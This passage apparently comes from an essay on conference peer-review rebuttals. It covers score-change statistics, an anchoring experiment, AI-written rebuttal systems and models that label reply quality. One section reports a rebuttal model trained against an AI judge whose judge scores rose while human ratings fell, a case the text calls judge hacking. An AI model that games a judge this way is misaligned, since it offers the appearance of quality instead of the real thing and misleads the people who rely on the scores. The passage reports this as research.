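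This briefly changed at ICLR, another machine learning conference. During the discussion period for its 2026 meeting, someone exploited a software flaw to publish the identities of authors and reviewers, and some reviewers came under pressure to change their scores. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) explains that the organisers reset every score to its value before the rebuttals, stopped the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who read the exchanges so far and estimated how each discussion would have ended. Acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, which the organisers took as a sign that the approach had worked. They had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance, so this doesn't show that the chairs judged the replies well.

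### How often scores change

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) collects figures from several conferences. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) adds data from two recent years of ICLR, whose scores the researchers saved before reviewers could overwrite them. The table includes NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, as well as ACL, which covers computational linguistics, and CHI, which covers human–computer interaction.

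| Conference | Reviews whose score changed | Effect on papers |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2016 | 9.8% | – |
| ACL 2018 | 13% | Probably changed the outcome for 6.6% |
| CHI 2020 | – | Moved the average score by half a point or more for 8% |
| ICLR 2024 | 19% | Pushed nearly 20% of the top 30% out of that group |
| ICLR 2025 | 25% | Pushed nearly 20% of the top 30% out of that group |

The ICLR figures include withdrawn papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) excludes them and finds that the share of unchanged ratings fell from 81% in 2023 to 69% in 2025.

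Whether scores tend to rise after a rebuttal also differs between conferences. In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) studied the ACL 2018 reviews whose writers had agreed to share them. After the rebuttals, 245 scores rose and 248 fell, and the average stayed at 3.17 out of 6. At ICLR in 2025, 10,728 scores rose and only 640 fell. The difference may arise because ICLR's discussions are public, last for weeks, and let authors revise their papers during them, but nobody has tested these explanations against one another.

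A small change in score can still decide whether a paper is accepted. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) reports that 65.6% of half-point changes in its review data crossed a boundary between recommendations. At ACL, about half the papers with at least one raised score were accepted, compared with 7% of those with at least one lowered score.

An unchanged score may mean only that the reviewer ignored the reply. At NeurIPS in 2016, reviewers joined the discussion after the rebuttal for only 34.4% of reviews. At ICLR in 2025, reviewers joined the discussion for 87% of the reviews whose score rose but only 39% of those whose score stayed the same. Authors still value the chance to reply. In a survey at a 2015 programming-languages conference, 96% agreed that they should be able to rebut their reviews, while only 41% thought their reviewers had enough expertise.

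### What predicts a change

Reviewers at ACL got access to the authors' response and the other reviews at the same time, so a revised score could reflect either. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. They gave it all the reviewers' scores and features of the response such as its length, politeness and specificity.

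The best predictors were the reviewer's own first score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Adding features of the response made a marginal but statistically significant improvement to the predictions, and the responses mattered most for borderline papers. A classifier of this kind can miss a decisive fact because it measures how specific a reply is, not whether it is correct. The responses were also a selective sample, since only 31% of authors agreed to share theirs.

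Gao and colleagues also rated the quality of responses to about 300 criticisms. The weak responses averaged 53 tokens and were usually polite, admitting the fault and vaguely promising to fix it. The strong ones averaged 90 tokens, cited line numbers and figures, and often disagreed with the reviewer.

Kargaran and colleagues found that at ICLR, too, the reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores best predicted score changes. Scores tended to rise after replies that backed a clarification with evidence and to stay the same after vague defences. But agreement or disagreement without a supporting argument was associated with increases almost as strongly as evidence was (coefficients of 0.19 and 0.23, each uncertain by about 0.1). Many changes, mostly increases, also came within an hour of the reviews' release, when few authors could have written a considered reply.

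These are correlations, and Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement* why the effect of the reply itself is hard to isolate. Each revised score reflects the content of the rebuttal, but also the reviewer's starting score and confidence, how much the reviewers agree on the paper, and how the discussion went. Area chairs often encourage reviewers to reach a consensus, so a reviewer may move towards the others without being convinced by the rebuttal.

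Reviewers agree more after rebuttals. Arbuzov and colleagues found that at ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 after rebuttals. They then simulated the process without giving reviewers any new information. They drew each simulated review's final score at random from the final scores of real reviews that had started with the same score and at a similar distance from the other reviewers' scores. The correlation still rose from 0.15 to 0.26, but the selection became less accurate. Only 57.7% of the papers chosen were among the best 32% in quality, compared with 61.3% before. Quality here means whatever independent reviewers' judgments of a paper have in common.

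The simulation shows that closer agreement after a reply is poor evidence that the reply brought anyone nearer to the truth. It can't show that real rebuttals do harm, because it assumes that reviewers learn nothing from replies.

Comparing independent committees is a better test. At NeurIPS in 2021, 882 papers each went through two committees. Arbuzov and colleagues note that the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. If the replies and discussion had brought both committees closer to a paper's real merits, their scores should have moved closer together. The two sets of reviewers may have raised different objections, though, and so learned different things from the replies.

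### Do reviewers stick to their first score?

*AgentReview* (2024) simulated peer review with language models as participants and found that removing the rebuttal phase hardly changed the final decisions. This also removed the reviewers' discussion with the area chair, so neither the replies nor the discussion seems to have mattered much. The researchers suggest that reviewers may *anchor*, adjusting too little from a first judgment when they receive new evidence. They also suggest that replies may improve all papers about equally, leaving the ranking unchanged.

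Liu and colleagues tested for anchoring in people. They recruited 108 PhD students and PhD holders who had recently published in a computing field, and split them evenly into two groups. In a half-hour video call, each participant reviewed the same invented paper about a tool for flagging untrustworthy products on shopping websites. Liu and colleagues falsely told participants that the study was about how animated figures affect reviews.

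The paper's main result appeared in an animated graph. The control group saw it working, with the outcome rising from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The experimental group saw it frozen on the first frame, where the outcome reached only 2.23. When asked on the review form to comment on any animated figures, these participants answered that they had seen none. The experimenter then acted surprised, secretly replaced the frozen graph with the working one, and asked them to reload the page and revise their reviews.

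Blaming a technical fault gave reviewers no reason to punish the authors for a mistake. It also meant that everyone in the experimental group received the same correction, whatever they had written. They then had the same information as the control group, so any remaining difference in scores would suggest anchoring.

| Average score | Frozen graph | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
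| Overall (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

The "evaluation" score rates how well the paper's evidence supports its conclusions. To compare the groups, the researchers estimated

A = P(C > R) + ½P(C = R),

where C is a randomly chosen control score and R a randomly chosen revised score. If reviewers anchor, A should be above 0.5. It was 0.50 for the overall score and 0.49 for the evaluation score, with no significant sign of anchoring in either (p = 0.61 for both).

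The evaluation score is the stronger evidence. The reviewers clearly adjusted it, though perhaps not fully, since A was 0.64 before the correction, which is outside the 95% interval for the revised scores (0.38 to 0.59). For the overall score, A was 0.59 before the correction, which is inside the interval afterwards (0.40 to 0.61). The frozen graph had lowered the overall score by only about half a point, and scores varied more than the researchers had planned for, so it is hard to tell from that score whether the reviewers adjusted fully or not at all.

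In an exploratory comparison, the 13 less confident reviewers in the experimental group ended up about half a point below the less confident controls, while there was no difference between the confident reviewers in the two groups. The groups are too small to support a conclusion, but an organisation might expect the same of an engineer who is new to the code.

Of the 54 people who saw the correction, 39 left their overall score unchanged, yet the group's average ended close to the control group's. Low rates of change at conferences therefore don't prove that reviewers are stubborn. If 9.8% of reviews change score, that may be too few, too many or about right, depending on how many of the replies were sound. Conferences don't know how many were, because they have no correct answers to check the replies against.

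The experiment also tested a correction that was easy to accept. Nobody disputed the new graph, no author argued for it, and accepting it didn't require the reviewer to admit a misreading. The equivalent in the sensor case would be a page of the specification that failed to load and then appeared, with the clause about empty lists on it. A contested reply is harder to accept because the reviewer must decide whether the argument is right and perhaps retract a criticism in front of colleagues. Laypeople who already held a view often kept it throughout a debate, and an expert may do the same when the reply is only an argument.

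The result is somewhat reassuring for designs that ask the same person to rule before and after reading a reply, at least when the reply supplies a plain fact.

In another experiment, at ICLR in 2025, randomly chosen reviewers received AI feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that these reviewers didn't change their scores more than the control group did, either before or during the rebuttal period. Those who revised their reviews after the feedback did raise their scores more during the rebuttals. But they chose to revise, and the researchers describe them as more engaged in general, so the feedback may not have caused the difference.

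### Replies written by AI

In 2026, two groups built systems that write rebuttals for authors. *Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) treats the task as persuasion. Its system, RebuttalAgent, first infers the reviewer's attitude, expertise and main concern, then chooses a strategy and writes a reply using passages from the paper. The researchers built it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it partly on the model's own scores of its replies for qualities such as persuasiveness, clarity and use of evidence.

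He et al. also trained a separate reward model, Rebuttal-RM, to score replies on attitude, clarity, persuasiveness and constructiveness, and used it mainly for evaluation. Its scores matched human ratings better than GPT-4.1's did. None of the four scores directly measures whether the reviewer's criticism was right or whether the reply is true. In part of the training data, an author's reply counted as high quality if the reviewer later raised their score for the paper, which may have happened because other reviewers liked the paper.

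Three experienced researchers rated replies to 100 criticisms without knowing which system had written them. RebuttalAgent averaged 9.57 out of 10, compared with 8.50 for the model it was built on. A version trained to imitate real authors' rebuttals averaged 6.75.

One variant shows the danger of training against a judge. When He and colleagues used Rebuttal-RM's scores as the training reward, the average score it gave rose slightly, from 9.42 to 9.45, but the average human score fell from 9.57 to 8.96. The two averages come from different sets of criticisms, and the human set is small, but judge hacking would produce this pattern. The human raters were also scoring the quality of the replies, not deciding whether the criticisms stood.

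In *Paper2Rebuttal*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) put more weight on evidence. Their system, also named RebuttalAgent, splits the reviews into separate concerns and gathers passages from the paper for each one, searching other literature if necessary. It then shows the author a plan before drafting. If a reviewer asks for a new experiment, the system adds it to a to-do list and leaves a placeholder in the draft rather than inventing a result. An organisation could similarly ask a producer to report that a test is still to be run when it cannot yet answer the critic.

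An AI judge scored the replies from 0 to 5 on nine qualities. The procedure raised the average from 3.85 to 4.23 with Gemini 3 Flash as the underlying model, and from 3.48 to 4.05 with GPT-5-mini. Support from evidence remained the lowest of the nine scores for all four models tested, although it is probably what an adjudicator needs most. Removing the system's internal checks slightly raised its score for covering the reviewer's points. Ma and colleagues found that the unchecked replies were longer and more generic, which a judge can mistake for thoroughness.

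The system's developers say it significantly reduces the mental effort of writing a rebuttal, but they ran their main experiments without human involvement and did not time anyone. Neither group tested whether reviewers make better decisions after reading an AI-written reply. If every criticism received a fluent reply, reviewing could even become slower, because reviewers could no longer take polish as a sign that the authors had a good answer.

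### Sorting replies by whether they answer the point

An adjudicator might save time if a model first marked which replies address the criticism. *Rebuttal Bench*, a test from Meta, measures how well models do this. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent build the test from public review exchanges in machine learning and other sciences, with people guiding the design. The model under test reads a criticism and the authors' reply, then marks the criticism as resolved, partly resolved, not resolved or deflected.

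Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100 on a version built from a one-sentence human instruction, and 65.9 on one built from detailed instructions and selected source material. The drop suggests that a strong model can still misjudge whether a reply resolves a criticism on carefully chosen cases. The scores don't show how often a model would mislabel an ordinary reply, because each version has only ten tasks, the agent was trying to make them hard, and the researchers kept the lowest-scoring version that passed their quality checks.

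In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose biological explanations for unexpected experimental findings and another criticise them. Claude Opus 4.6 then split the criticisms into 332 demands and labelled the first copy's response to each.

| Label | What the producer did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Conceded | Withdrew, corrected or weakened the claim | 61% |
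| Answered | Gave a reason or evidence, or a stated ground for refusing | 27% |
| Partial | Met some of the demand | 9% |
| Dropped | Did not take up the demand | 3% |

An expert could use these labels to decide what kind of attention each dispute needs. After a concession, the expert can go straight to the change. If a demand was dropped, the expert has only the criticism to assess. The expert has to weigh both sides only in the answered and partial cases, which make up 36% of the total. Suppose 100 exchanges have the same shares and each takes five minutes to read in full. Reading them all in full would take 500 minutes, while reading 36 in full and spending one minute on each of the other 64 would take 244.

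That saving depends on the concessions being right. Byun and colleagues reran the process several times from the same starting explanations. Without criticism, the runs always ended with the same biological mechanisms. After one round of criticism, 58% to 76% of the matched explanations described different mechanisms, depending on the finding. If the critic reliably steered the producer towards the correct explanation, the runs should have agreed more often. Nobody yet knows the true mechanisms, so the study can't show how many concessions were mistakes. But an expert who only skims the concessions could easily miss one where the producer abandoned a right answer.

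The "answered" label has a similar limitation. The labelling model was told to judge only whether the reply engaged with the demand, not which side was right. In the sensor case, replying that the specification excludes empty lists would earn the label even if the producer had invented that clause. An engineer who treated "answered" as "settled" would accept the faulty code. The label is safer as a guide to what to check first. A model with access to the specification could also check whether the clause exists.

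Neither Li and colleagues nor Byun and colleagues measured whether such labels save experts time or improve their rulings. A conference could show the labels to randomly chosen area chairs and record how long they spend on each paper, but it couldn't check whether their decisions were correct. In disputes over code, researchers could check engineers' rulings against hidden tests. They could also see whether engineers who see "answered" beside a reply stop checking whether the answer is true.
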